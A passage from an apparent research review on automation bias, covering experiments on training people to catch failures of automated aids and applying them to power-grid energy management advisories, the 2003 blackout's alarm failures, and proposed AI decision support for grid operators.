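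The rest of the conflict arises because "training" covers several different activities. Trainees can practise the task for longer. Instructors can warn them that the aid may be wrong and tell them to check it, teach them what automation bias is and which errors it causes, or make the aid fail. Researchers have tried all of these outside process control, mostly in flight simulations, and the results differ enough that a general verdict on training means little.

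### More practice

Most of the evidence on practice comes from a laboratory at Banaras Hindu University, which used the same kind of flight simulation as the 1993 experiment on complacency. People did tracking and fuel management by hand while an automatic routine detected engine malfunctions. *Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment by Singh, Sharma and Parasuraman in which people first did all three tasks by hand for 30 or 60 minutes. The longer practice did not make them less complacent once the routine took over the engine task.

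People who practise manually learn to recognise a malfunction but get no experience of supervising the routine. In *Monitoring Performance and Mental Workload in an Automated System*, Singh, Singh and Saha (2007) therefore had 80 people practise with the routine switched on, again for 30 or 60 minutes. In the hour-long test that followed, those who had practised for 30 minutes caught 49.1 per cent of the malfunctions that the routine missed, and those who had practised for 60 minutes caught 50.8 per cent.

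The published F statistic implies a 95 per cent confidence interval for this difference from about 8 points worse to 11 points better. Doubling the practice time could therefore have had a modest benefit that the experiment missed, but not a large one. People with more practice had become better at the task and reacted faster to the malfunctions they caught, but they were not noticeably more likely to look at the engine gauges.

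The instructions may have kept detection low in both groups. They told participants to pay attention only to tracking and fuel management, but also to detect and correct any malfunction that the routine missed. Participants who took the first part literally would have neglected the gauges no matter how long they had practiced.

It is also unclear how often the routine failed during practice, because the paper gives the routine's reliability only for the test. If the failure rate was similar in both, people who practiced for 60 minutes encountered about twice as many failures as those who practiced for 30. The experiment would then suggest that more failures of the same kind add little benefit, but it would not show whether experiencing failures is better than experiencing none, since both groups would have had some.

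The routine's behaviour during the test mattered much more than practice. Half the participants worked with a routine that caught a constant 87.5 per cent of malfunctions, and they detected 40.9 per cent of those it missed. For the other half, the routine alternated every ten minutes between catching 87.5 and 56.25 per cent, and they detected 59.1 per cent of those it missed. This 18-point difference replicates the main finding from 1993. People with the variable routine also met more failures, which may have given them more reason to keep looking.

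Practice may work better partway through a long period of automation than before it. In an experiment by Mouloua, Parasuraman and Molloy, also described by Singh and colleagues, an automated routine caught 87.5 per cent of malfunctions throughout. After 40 minutes, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes and then handed it back. A second group did the same only if its members had been catching fewer than 55 per cent of the routine's failures. The groups performed about equally well before the manual period, but detection improved after it.

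During those ten minutes the routine detected no malfunctions, so participants had to find them all themselves. The manual period therefore resembled a run of missed faults, but a tone and a message announced it 30 seconds beforehand, which avoided deceiving or surprising anyone. However, the experimenters measured the benefit for only 40 minutes afterwards, and an operator who takes over a task for a while learns nothing about how the automation fails.

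### Warnings and lessons about bias

Telling people to check an aid is the easiest remedy, and most experiments on failure exposure use it as the comparison. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared it with a fuller lesson in an experiment published as *Automation bias and errors* (2000). Skitka's final report to NASA, in *Automation*, gives the details.

The 144 participants were students who flew a simulated aircraft, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. The pilot kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone, and pressed another when the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. An automated aid announced these events and said which button to press. Over four flights, it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives, such as reporting a gauge in the red zone when the gauge was normal.

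Every participant heard that the aid was good but imperfect, and that the gauges and the map were always right. The experimenters then varied what else they said:

| Instruction before the flights | Average commission errors out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid's directives | 3.84 |
| You must check the aid's directives | 3.31 |
| You must check them; people tend to rely too much on such aids, which leads to omission and commission errors, and this is how to avoid both | 2.59 |

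People who learned about the errors made about a third fewer commission errors than those given the ordinary instruction. Just ordering people to check did not significantly reduce these errors, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" with each directive or adding a second crew member.

Skitka reports an F value of 12.80 for the effect of instructions, but the published averages and standard deviations, with 32 crews per group, give a value of about 3.8. By that calculation, crews given the lesson still made fewer errors than crews given the ordinary instruction, by somewhere between 0.4 and 2.1 out of six. Their advantage over crews who were only ordered to check could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a lesson combined with an order to check helps than that the explanation made the difference.

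Even the best-instructed group followed 43 per cent of the wrong directives. Checking a directive took only a glance at a gauge on the same screen, which is far less effort than in AutoCAMS, where each reading takes a click. But participants were also tracking a target that never stopped moving, and nearly all the directives were right. Many may have thought a glance at the gauge wasn't worth the attention it took from the joystick.

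None of the instructions reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. One possible reason is that a directive on the screen reminds people of the lesson, but nothing appears when the aid misses an event, so they have to remember to keep checking the gauges while doing something else. Omission errors were also less common to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

The lesson therefore had the same gap as training with wrong diagnoses in AutoCAMS, which did not increase monitoring between alarms. The gap in AutoCAMS might have come from what the trainees had experienced, but the lesson explicitly covered both kinds of error, so its gap cannot have come from leaving out omission errors. Keeping watch without a prompt may be harder to teach.

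The Berlin experiments compared failure exposure only with a vague warning. Skitka's more detailed lesson named the errors and described how to avoid them, which is much of what a trainee might otherwise learn from a staged failure. No group in Skitka's experiment trained with staged failures, so the results do not show which method is better, but they make it harder to assume that failure exposure would beat a good explanation as easily as it beat the vague warning.

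### Failures that leave no trace

Findings on the first-failure effect are mixed. In AutoCAMS, the warned group made far fewer omission errors at the second missed fault than at the first. However, an earlier experiment in Skitka's NASA report shows that people can repeat a mistake many times.

Eighty students worked alone on eight flights in the same simulation, half of them with the aid and half without. The flights contained 100 events that needed a response, and the aid failed to announce six of them. People with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for people without it, who had to watch the gauges themselves.

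The aid also gave six wrong directives, of which participants followed 3.92 on average. Nine of the 39 people in the analysis followed all six, so five earlier wrong directives did not stop them from following the sixth. If everyone had been equally likely to follow each directive, only about three people (8 per cent) would have followed all six, so some participants evidently followed the aid much more consistently than others.

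The most likely explanation is that they never found out. If nobody pressed the button for a gauge in the red zone, the gauge returned to a safe value after 10 seconds, leaving no evidence. Participants received feedback after the practice flights, but the report mentions none during the experiment. In AutoCAMS, by contrast, both kinds of failure have visible consequences.

The participants underestimated the aid's reliability. On average, they thought it announced about 81 per cent of events and that about 82 per cent of its directives were right, when the true figure was 94 per cent for both. This general suspicion was evidently not enough to make them look at the gauges at the right moment. Those who thought the aid had given more wrong directives tended to follow fewer of them (the correlation was −0.44), but perhaps only because people who caught the wrong directives could count them.

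Feedback must identify the failure for people to learn from it. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment in which telling participants whether they were succeeding or failing at the task made no difference to how many of the routine's failures they detected. Someone who hears only that the last session went badly does not know whether the problem was in the tracking, the fuel or an engine gauge they had not checked. In the AutoCAMS training with missed faults, trainees wrote down each fault and then learned how well they had done, which gave them a much better chance of discovering what the aid had missed.

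This may explain some of the disagreement over the first-failure effect. If the aid's first failure has obvious consequences, an experiment should find that people handle the next one much better. If the first failure has no consequences, people may handle the second no better. Differences in difficulty between the failures can hide either pattern.

### A staged failure in aircraft teams

In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) tried a form of failure exposure in teamwork. Thirty teams, each with a navigator, a photographer and a pilot, flew a simulated drone to photograph ground targets. The participants believed the pilot was a computer program, but it was a researcher in another room who followed a script and communicated with them by text.

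All the teams had 30 minutes of instruction from slides and a 40-minute training mission. Ten teams received ordinary training as a control. Another ten received calibration training, meant to give them realistic expectations of the supposed program, which the researchers called the agent. In the slides, the researchers told these teams that the agent was still in development, made mistakes, and would require persistence. During the training mission, the agent was slow to answer a message, and a researcher prompted the teams to resend it because the agent might be malfunctioning.

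The last ten teams received coordination training. In their training mission, the agent passed on information early and asked for anything it needed after 20 seconds, instead of the 60 seconds in the standard script. The researchers hoped the participants would get into the habit of sharing information before anyone asked for it.

The teams then flew five 40-minute missions. The first had no failures, and each of the others had two. Some were failures of the agent, which misunderstood messages, applied the wrong speed and altitude, or flew towards an enemy position while reporting that it was on course. Others were equipment failures, such as the photographer's flight data disappearing or the screens losing power. A failure counted as overcome if the team solved the problem within a set time, usually seven minutes.

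| Outcome | Coordination training, compared with control | Calibration training, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Overcoming the agent's failures | Better | No significant improvement |
| Overcoming equipment failures | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Efficiency in photographing targets | Better | No significant difference |
| Offering information before being asked | More often | No significant difference |
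| Agreement with "I trusted the pilot" after the last mission | No significant difference | Higher |

Calibration training did not help teams deal with the agent's failures, which was its main practical purpose. After five missions, the calibration teams agreed with the statement "I trusted the pilot" more than either of the other groups, apparently because they had expected some mistakes. But a longer questionnaire about the agent's ability, integrity and benevolence showed no such effect.

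In AutoCAMS, an early failure lowered trust and was followed by more checking. Johnson and colleagues designed their training to make trust more resistant to failures, and on one measure it succeeded. A trainer who wanted operators to check an aid more closely might not welcome that result. Johnson and colleagues wanted people to recognise the agent's mistakes but keep working with it, because only the pilot could steer the aircraft and distrust would have gained the operator little. Distrust may be much more useful to an operator who can take manual control.

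The result is weak evidence against failure exposure in general. The teams experienced one slow reply, and a researcher beside them explained it and told them what to do, so they did not have to discover the problem themselves. A slow reply is also easy to notice, whereas detecting wrong flight settings and false position reports requires comparing the agent's actions with other information. If people learn about the particular function that failed, as the Berlin results suggest, practice with a slow reply should not have prepared them for a pilot that gave false reports. The same teams also received a warning, so even if the training had worked, the experiment could not have separated the effect of the staged failure from that of the slides.

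Coordination training was the only training that helped teams overcome the agent's mistakes, even though it contained no failures. After noticing a failure, a team still had to get the right information to the pilot before the target passed, repeatedly if necessary, and the coordination teams had practised sending information promptly.

This finding needs some caution because the researchers had expected coordination training to help with equipment failures and calibration training to help with the agent's failures. With ten teams per group and only three agent failures per team, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.024 for the comparison with the control group). Johnson and colleagues suggest that equipment failures required more improvisation, such as sending a message through a different teammate, which their training had not covered.

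The experiment provides little evidence on whether teams learned from one failure to the next. Their success in handling the agent's failures did not change significantly over the missions, but each failure was different and all teams faced them in the same order. A team that had learned something from a misunderstood message might still have done badly when the agent flew off towards the enemy.

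### AI advice and physicians

The same problem arises with chatbots, but across a wider range of questions. An aid like AFIRA chooses from nine possible faults, and the readings that would expose a mistake are always in the same place. A chatbot can answer almost any question fluently, and the person may have to work out what evidence would contradict the answer, as when a physician reads a plausible but wrong diagnosis and has no red alarm to check.

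A randomised trial tested physicians who had been trained in AI literacy, meaning an understanding of what AI systems can do and how to judge their output. Those whose chatbot gave some erroneous advice reached an accuracy of 73.3 per cent, compared with 84.9 per cent for those whose chatbot gave no erroneous advice. Erroneous advice therefore lowered accuracy by 11.6 percentage points despite the training. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training reduced this loss.

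That is compatible with Skitka's results. Her students also knew that their aid could be wrong. The group that had learned most about automation bias did better than the others but still followed more than 40% of the wrong directives. AI literacy training is in the same category as warnings and lessons about bias. The trial did not test exposure to failures, so it should not count as evidence that such exposure does not work with AI advice.

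To test that, a study would have to give all the physicians the same lesson and have only some of them also work through cases in which the chatbot is wrong. These physicians would have to commit to a diagnosis before learning of the error, and the instructor would then show them which finding contradicted the advice. Later, both groups would face new errors without warning. Some should resemble the errors in training and others should not, because a physician who has learned to look for an invented test result may still accept a diagnosis that ignores a real one.

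Such training might be more useful in medicine than in AutoCAMS, where operators soon discover a wrong repair. A physician may not learn for weeks that a diagnosis was wrong, and may never learn it if the patient goes elsewhere. In a training case, the instructor can reveal the mistake while the physician still remembers why they accepted the diagnosis.

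## Energy management system advisories and how they fail

A power grid operator, like an AutoCAMS operator, can check the system's advice against measurements. But there are far too many measurements to watch, and the operator sees nearly all of them through the energy management system (EMS), which also gives the advice. A single fault can therefore both silence an alarm and slow the displays where the operator might have noticed the problem.

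### From a measurement to an advisory

An advisory is an alarm, assessment or recommended action that the EMS or a connected tool presents to an operator. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes the functions that produce advisories.

The first is telemetry, in which units at power plants and substations measure voltages and power flows and register whether each breaker, a large automatic switch, is open or closed. A central computer collects these readings at intervals of a few seconds to several minutes. Alarm software then compares them with what they should be. It sends the operator a status alarm when a breaker has changed position and a limit alarm when a voltage or flow has left its permitted range.

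Instruments cover only part of the network, and their readings never agree perfectly. A state estimator therefore fits a mathematical model of the network to the readings and calculates the voltage at every connection point and the flow on every line. The usual method chooses the values that minimise

**the sum of ((measured value − calculated value) ÷ typical error of the instrument)²**

Suppose three lines meet at a substation that neither produces nor consumes power. The meters show 300 megawatts (MW) arriving on one line, and 180 and 150 MW leaving on the other two. These readings can't all be right, because they show 30 MW more leaving than arriving. If the meters are equally accurate, the best estimate changes each reading by 10 MW, to 310 in and 170 and 140 out. If the third meter breaks and shows 450 MW instead of 150, each reading has to change by 110 MW, which suggests bad data.

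Contingency analysis starts from this estimate and calculates what would overload if a particular line or generator were lost. Operators try to keep the network able to survive the loss of any single element, a condition known as N-1 security. For the loss of a line, a common approximation is

**flow on line B after losing line A = present flow on B + share × present flow on A**

If A carries 800 MW, B carries 700 MW, and 40 per cent of A's power would move to B, then B would carry 700 + 0.4 × 800 = 1,020 MW after losing A. If B's emergency limit is 1,000 MW, the EMS warns that losing A would overload B. The operator or a connected tool then has to work out a remedy, which may be to shift generation between power plants, switch lines, or disconnect some customers (load shedding).

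An error at any step can suppress this warning. If the meter on B reads 50 MW too low and the estimator fails to correct it, the predicted flow is 970 MW and no warning appears. The same happens if a third line, C, has gone out of service but the model still includes it, because the program then assigns some of A's power to C. If it calculates B's share as 25 per cent, it predicts only 900 MW.

The limit may also be wrong. FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility where the 2003 blackout began, calculated many of its emergency limits assuming that a wind of 1.9 metres per second would cool the lines. On the afternoon of the blackout, the wind in parts of the Akron area was no more than 0.6 metres per second.

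### What the operator sees when an advisory fails

An operator in the middle of a shift cannot see which step has gone wrong, only what is on the screen. Four appearances cover most failures:

| What the operator sees | What may have happened | Independent data that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | The alarm software has stopped, or a reading never arrived | Raw breaker and flow readings; a neighbouring utility's readings from the other end of the line; calls from power plants and field crews |
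| An old estimate, or none | The model has a line's status wrong, data are missing, or someone has switched the program off | The time of the last solution; the neighbours' records of lines out of service |
| A confident but wrong assessment | The program used false but plausible data or an outdated model, or never examined the relevant contingency | A neighbour's separate analysis; measured flows after a line really trips, compared with the prediction |
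| A false alarm | A sensor or breaker contact is faulty | Flow and voltage at both ends of the line |

Data are independent in this sense if they do not pass through the part that failed. Raw readings on an EMS display can expose a stalled alarm program, but they cannot expose a broken meter that supplies both the display and the alarm program. Comparing two programs that use the same estimate does not check the estimate.

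The absence of an alarm is the hardest of the four to notice, and it corresponds to the misses in the AutoCAMS experiments. Designers can make this failure visible by adding an alarm that sounds when the alarm software stops.

Operators can more easily notice an unsolved estimate if the screen displays an error or the time of the last solution. It becomes dangerous when old values stay on the screen without a timestamp. At FirstEnergy, pens recorded the system's load and other quantities on paper charts. When the computers feeding the charts failed in 2003, the paper kept moving and the pens drew a straight line at the last valid value. A real load is never that steady, but the investigators found no sign that any operator noticed or reported the flat line.

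A wrong assessment can resemble either kind of laboratory failure. Contingency analysis predicts what would happen if a line tripped (disconnected automatically). If it fails to show an overload that would occur, the error is a miss, but to the operator it looks like a completed check. If the assessment names the wrong line or remedy, the error is closer to a false diagnosis. Operators may also take much longer to discover these errors than they did in AutoCAMS, where the alarm stayed red after a wrong repair. Most of the time the line doesn't trip, so nobody learns whether the prediction was right.

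False alarms are usually the easiest to refute. If an alarm shows that a line is open but both ends still carry several hundred megawatts, the breaker signal is probably wrong. The check takes time, though, and alarms can arrive in large numbers even when all of them are true. Kroposki (2025) points out in *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* that ordinary weather can set off many alarms. An operator working through a long list may overlook the important one.

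Partial EMS failures are not unusual. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations* refers to 521 EMS events that companies voluntarily reported to NERC, the North American reliability body, between October 2013 and April 2019, or about eight a month. But these were spread over many companies, so an individual operator may seldom have experienced one.

### FirstEnergy's alarms stop

The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut power to an area with about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario. It began in northern Ohio, where three of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and failed within 36 minutes. FirstEnergy's operators learned of these failures late because their alarms had already stopped working.

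The last valid alarm arrived at 14:14 Eastern Daylight Time. The alarm software then stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up behind it. The rest of the EMS generally kept collecting accurate readings, and the operators could still use it to control their equipment. But nothing on their screens indicated that the alarms had stopped, because the system had no alarm for that failure.

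The server that ran the alarm software failed at 14:41. Its programs, including the stalled alarm software, moved automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Each failure automatically paged the company's computer staff. They restarted the main server at 15:08, saw that all its programs were running, and believed they had solved the problem, but the alarm software was still frozen. The investigators found no indication that the computer staff told the control room about the failures or asked the operators whether alarms were arriving again.

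Several cues reached the control room in the meantime:

| Time | Event | Cue for FirstEnergy's operators |
|---|---|---|
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line trips and reconnects | American Electric Power (AEP), the utility at the other end, phones about it at 14:32 |
| 14:36 | – | A technician phones to report that a remote EMS terminal is dead |
| 14:54 | Both servers are down | Charts go flat; screens that normally refresh in 1 to 3 seconds take up to 59 |
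| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line trips | None from the alarms |
| 15:19 | – | AEP phones again, now with confirmation from equipment at the site |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line trips | From 15:35, power plants and another control centre phone about electrical disturbances |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton trips for the last time | AEP phones at 15:45 |

After AEP's first call, FirstEnergy staff discussed why they had seen no sign of the trip, but they found no evidence of it in their own control room and did not pursue it. When AEP phoned again at 15:19, the FirstEnergy operator replied that he saw no problem because there had been no alarms. AEP had doubts too, and a minute later its staff decided the site equipment's record was a "fluke" and looked for another explanation.

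The cues were also scattered. The operator responsible for voltage sat across the hall from the transmission operators, and they kept separate handwritten logs. Unlike many control rooms, FirstEnergy's had no map board, a wall display of the network that might have shown which lines were out. A tree-trimming crew that saw the Hanna–Juniper fault misreported it as a fault on another line, Eastlake–Juniper. The operator could see power flowing on Eastlake–Juniper, which should have ruled out a fault there, but the contradiction added to the confusion.

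At 15:42, 88 minutes after the last valid alarm, a transmission operator told the computer staff that nothing seemed to be updating, although people kept phoning about trips. "I think we've got something seriously sick," he said. The Task Force gives this account in most of its report, though one passage suggests that the computer staff told the operators about the alarms instead. Around 15:45, the shift supervisor told his manager that they seemed to be losing the system.

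By then FirstEnergy had few options left, and no one tried to shed load. The investigators calculated that shedding 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line tripped at 16:06 could have prevented the wider blackout, but they also thought it might already have been too late by 15:46.

Another tool, contingency analysis, could have warned the operators earlier. FirstEnergy ran a state estimator every 30 minutes and expected its staff to run the contingency analysis by hand when they had doubts about the network. After 15:05, when the first of the three lines tripped, the network no longer met the N-1 standard. Nobody consulted the analysis that afternoon. It is unclear whether the analysis would have given the right answer, because the investigators had not established whether its data on which lines were in service were up to date.

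### MISO's estimator and its outdated monitor

FirstEnergy had a backup in MISO, the Midwest Independent System Operator, which coordinated reliability for 37 control areas. MISO normally ran its state estimator every five minutes. At about 12:15 the estimator produced a result with an unacceptably large mismatch, because its model still included a line that had gone out of service.

An analyst switched off the automatic runs to look for the cause. He corrected the line's status and obtained a good estimate at 13:00 and a good contingency analysis at 13:07, but forgot to switch the automatic runs back on before going to lunch. MISO discovered the oversight at about 14:40. By then another line, Stuart–Atlanta in southern Ohio, had tripped, and its new status had not reached the model. The estimator now ran but could not reach a solution.

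At 15:09 a system engineer told a MISO operator that Stuart–Atlanta seemed to be the problem. The operator mistakenly said the line was in service, and the engineer spent another 20 minutes trying to make the estimator work on that assumption. The operator then phoned PJM, the neighbouring coordinator responsible for the line, and learned that it was out. With the status corrected, contingency analysis worked at 15:41. Both tools were back in full automatic operation at 16:04, about two minutes before the blackout began to spread.

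MISO also used a simpler program that monitored flowgates, groups of lines with limited capacity. The program's model did not include the loss of Harding–Chamberlin at 15:05, so it failed to predict that losing Hanna–Juniper would cause an overload. MISO phoned FirstEnergy at 15:36 to warn of this risk, but Hanna–Juniper had tripped four minutes earlier.

Both programs failed because the model wrongly included a line, but they failed in different ways. The estimator compares its model with the readings. When the two conflicted, it could not solve, and MISO's staff could see that something was wrong. The flowgate monitor kept producing results that looked normal, so staff had less reason to distrust it.

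MISO's alarm software did work, and it registered the breakers that opened when the Harding–Chamberlin line tripped. But it displayed them only as breaker changes, so an operator had to look up separately which line they belonged to. MISO did not discover the loss of the line until that evening.

The Task Force contradicts itself on how much MISO could see. It says contingency analysis was effectively out of service until 16:04, but also reports that the analysis showed several hundred violations around 15:00, some on FirstEnergy's network. If the second statement is right, MISO's staff had some warning, but the list of violations was too long to be of much use.

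AEP and PJM also nearly applied the wrong remedy. At 15:35 AEP asked PJM to cut scheduled power transfers by 350 MW to relieve the Star–South Canton line. The request was unusually large, and PJM was still checking it when the line tripped. The investigators later found that the cut would have had little effect, because most of the power on the line was going to local customers. The operators had access all afternoon to a program that could have shown this.

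### Was it complacency?

The Task Force attributes FirstEnergy's part in the failure to "inadequate situational awareness". It says the company lacked procedures for telling operators the state of their tools and for testing those tools after repairs, had no backup displays, and was inadequately prepared for emergencies, and that its computer staff and operators communicated poorly. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) also traces the causes to what people and organisations decided and failed to do, and rejects the alarm processor's failure as an explanation, but neither account amounts to a finding of complacency.

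The operators made omission errors by overlooking lost lines that their alarms had not signaled. At 15:19 one of them treated the lack of an alarm as evidence against a direct report from the other end of the line, which resembles automation bias. The investigators also write that operators used outdated information to discount what others told them.

But to show complacency by Moray and Inagaki's standard, investigators would need to know how often the operators looked at the raw readings and how often they should have looked. The published evidence comes largely from phone transcripts, logs and interviews, which record what people said and did but not which displays they checked. Scanning by hand would also have been slow, because the operators would have had to go through many separate screens, sometimes waiting nearly a minute for each.

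FirstEnergy staff told the investigators that the alarm software had failed before, and one man with experience as an operator said this failure did not surprise him. If the operators on duty had been through those earlier failures, the experience did not lead them to suspect another one quickly, which would count against the idea that experiencing a failure is enough to prevent complacency. However, the investigators do not say what those operators had experienced, and the company said the software had never failed in this way before.

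MISO's case fits complacency even less well. The analyst who forgot to restore the automatic runs had been checking the estimator closely and had just found and corrected an error in it. At the time, MISO considered both the estimator and the contingency analysis unfinished. The operator relied on a false belief about the Stuart–Atlanta line, and the investigators do not say where it came from.

The best-supported interpretation is that the alarm failure left people with a false picture of the network and their organisations gave them few ways to correct it. Complacency may have contributed, but the evidence cannot show how much.

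### AI advisories in use, on trial and proposed

AI software is now adding to these advisories, though grid companies mostly use it for work outside real-time control. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that utilities use it to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. PJM already uses an AI tool, HyperQ, to review applications from power plants that want to connect to its grid. Khan (2026), in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, says HyperQ checks, for example, whether applicants have proved their right to use a site.

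Control-room operators use demand forecasts to decide how much generation to have ready. Errors in these forecasts are relatively easy to discover because the actual demand is known within hours or days. Contingency analysis can rarely be checked against actual outcomes in this way.

AI that recommends actions to operators in real time is at an earlier stage. Khan, PJM's chief strategy officer, lists better outage planning and help with operator training among the uses of AI tools for PJM and its members, and says that PJM is not talking about autonomous operation of the grid. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, is optimistic about recommendations. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) states that decision support based on machine learning "can assist" operators in critical moments, but this describes a capability and is weaker evidence than a record of use in the control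 room.

The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission funds the development of AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, according to Larson (2026) in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. Trials with operators can be very small. In one, researchers tried an early neural-network recommender for contingency analysis on a simulated grid with a single pilot participant.

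Generative AI, which includes chatbots, has largely been proposed for control rooms rather than used in them. The US national laboratory NREL has described eGridGPT, a concept for a generative model for the electric grid. Kroposki, of the National Laboratory of the Rockies, describes generative AI as a future control-room technology but notes that energy systems have used other kinds of AI for decades.

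These tools can fail in all four ways in the table, but they probably make confident but wrong assessments a larger share of the failures. A state estimator has a built-in test, because its results must obey the physics of the network and roughly match the readings. When they don't, it reports a large mismatch or fails to solve, as MISO's did. A neural network trained to recommend actions is more like MISO's flowgate monitor. Unless its designers add a similar test, it will normally produce a recommendation from any complete set of inputs, including false ones.

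Unfamiliar conditions are a second source of error. In February 2021, extreme cold pushed demand in Texas to 69 gigawatts, which Kroposki compares with 57 for a typical winter peak and 67 for an extreme one. A forecasting model trained only on earlier, milder winters would have had to extrapolate, and its output might have looked just as certain as usual. Unusual conditions also cause errors in older tools, as FirstEnergy's wind assumption shows, but an engineer can find that assumption in a document and change it.

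Finding the cause of an error may be harder with AI. MISO's staff eventually traced their unsolved estimate to the status of one line, but an expert quoted by Wilden said that most utilities wouldn't be able to trace what information an AI system had used, what it had done with it, and why. Wilden also reports that inconsistent outputs limit wider use. If a tool gives good advice one day and bad advice in a similar situation the next, an operator can't easily learn when to check it.

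A chatbot creates another problem because it can explain a wrong recommendation fluently. In AutoCAMS, a wrong diagnosis led some people to remember a low flow as normal. A persuasive explanation might strengthen that effect, though no experiment with grid operators has shown this. The explanation also isn't independent evidence if the chatbot took its data from the EMS. For example, a chatbot connected to FirstEnergy's alarm list at 15:19 could have told the operator that there were no alarms.

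AI could also have prevented some of the failures of 2003. A program that read the raw breaker data could have detected that lines were opening without alarms, or shown MISO's operators which line their breaker alarms belonged to. Conventional software could do both. For the operator, it matters more that the second program has its own access to the measurements than that it uses AI.

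## Applying the results to the training of grid operators

Independent measurements protect the network only if operators check them, and experiencing automation failures in training might teach operators to do so. But no published experiment appears to have tested this with grid operators or on a grid simulator. Applying the AutoCAMS results to control rooms is therefore an inference, and its strength depends on how similar the two settings are.

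### Training with false readings

The closest precedent dates from 2006. After the 2003 blackout, researchers at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory wanted to train operators to recognise false information from broken instruments or hackers. According to the laboratory's press release, *New system trains good grid operators with bad data* (2006), they were surprised to learn from vendors that simulator training did not normally cover this. They worked with one vendor, AREVA T&D, to let instructors insert plausible false data. Dagle (2006), in *"Partial Panel" Operator Training*, describes the resulting course as a way to make operators lose their situational awareness on a simulator. "Partial panel" is a pilots' term for flying with some instruments out of action.

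Experienced operators from the Bonneville Power Administration worked a simulated shift with faulty instruments and fake signals, had a lesson on cyber security, and then worked a second shift. Dagle reported that once operators knew information could be bad, they found faults faster and were better at devising new courses of action, though their responses varied widely. A researcher in Kentucky Living's *New Tricks For Training Grid Watchdogs* says the operators found the scenarios realistic.

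The pilot class shows that a utility's operators will accept this kind of training. It is weak evidence that the training works, because the published accounts give no figures and mention no comparison group or later test. The second shift may have gone better because of the lesson, or because the operators had just practised on the same simulator.

Other studies with grid operators have mostly examined whether a tool is usable, whether operators trust it, and whether it helps them restore power faster. In a nuclear pilot experiment, researchers deliberately showed licensed operators false indicator values. They wanted to learn how false values affect safety and workload, not whether the experience makes operators check more afterwards.

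### From one student to a control room

AutoCAMS and a grid control room differ in at least five ways that could change the effect of failure exposure:

| | AutoCAMS | Grid control room | Possible effect on the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Engineering students new to the plant | Certified operators | Operators may spot contradictions sooner, but have older habits to change |
| Staffing | One person | A team, with support staff and neighbouring utilities | A colleague may catch the error, or each may assume that another has checked |
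| Time with the aid | Hours | Years | A long run of correct advice may wear the benefit away |
| Correct answer | One, confirmed within about a minute | Often uncertain, and sometimes never confirmed | Operators may not discover that the advice was wrong |
| Checking | One click per reading | Several displays, a calculation or a phone call | Each check costs more, so operators have more reason to skip it |

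The effect of failure training on teams is the hardest to predict. In Skitka's flight simulation, adding a second crew member did not reduce commission errors, but both people were looking at the same screen. Operators at a neighbouring utility have their own instruments, so a phone call from them can expose an error that everyone in the control room shares. Training a whole crew together would let operators practise taking such calls seriously. *Naturalistic Decision Making For Power System Operators* also recommends training teams together on realistic grid simulators.

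Errors are harder to define when a problem may have more than one workable answer. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI decision support in transmission control rooms as "still in its infancy" and GridOptions as one of the first such tools in use. GridOptions offers operators several plans for relieving an overloaded part of the network. Two plans may both work, but one may leave a larger safety margin while the other costs less. A trainer cannot mark the operator's choice between them as right or wrong, but can still record whether the operator checked the readings the chosen plan depends on.

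The time needed for checking may matter most. In the Berlin experiment with an early failure, the extra checks added little time. Suppose that a grid operator receives 40 advisories in a 12-hour shift and needs three minutes to check each one fully. The checks would take two hours, and other work would suffer. Operators therefore need to learn which advisories to check fully. AutoCAMS participants never had to make this choice because the experimenters told them to check every diagnosis.

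### The objection from nuclear simulators

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, doubt that results from simple laboratory tasks apply to complex work at all. They mainly criticize the "lumberjack" model, which holds that more automation improves routine performance but makes things worse when the automation fails, just as taller trees fall harder. A meta-analysis of 18 studies supported the model, but Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of those studies had non-student participants, and that these four offered little support.

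Jamieson and Skraaning then tested the model with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear control room (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). The crews carried out realistic procedures with varying amounts of automation. Their situation awareness increased with more automation, which contradicts the model. The model's predicted effects on workload and on the handling of failures did not appear.

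Jamieson and Skraaning's earlier slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), review four simulator studies. In one, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power while operators helped when systems failed. The researchers found 17 moments when operators had probably lost track of the plant, but after experts reviewed these, the researchers concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. In another study, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without affecting how people handled failures. That study is weaker evidence about professional crews than it seems, because the slides list its participants as licensed operators in one place but elsewhere describe them as mostly engineers, each working alone.

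Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the 2020 experiment had not tested the model. The automated procedure system never failed. A valve in the plant failed to close, and the system went on supporting the crew, so one would expect more support to do no harm. They also objected that:

- the experiment had no measure of routine performance;
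- with eight crews in each condition, it might have missed a real effect;
- its test of situation awareness measured whether operators knew which readings were important, but not whether they knew the current values;
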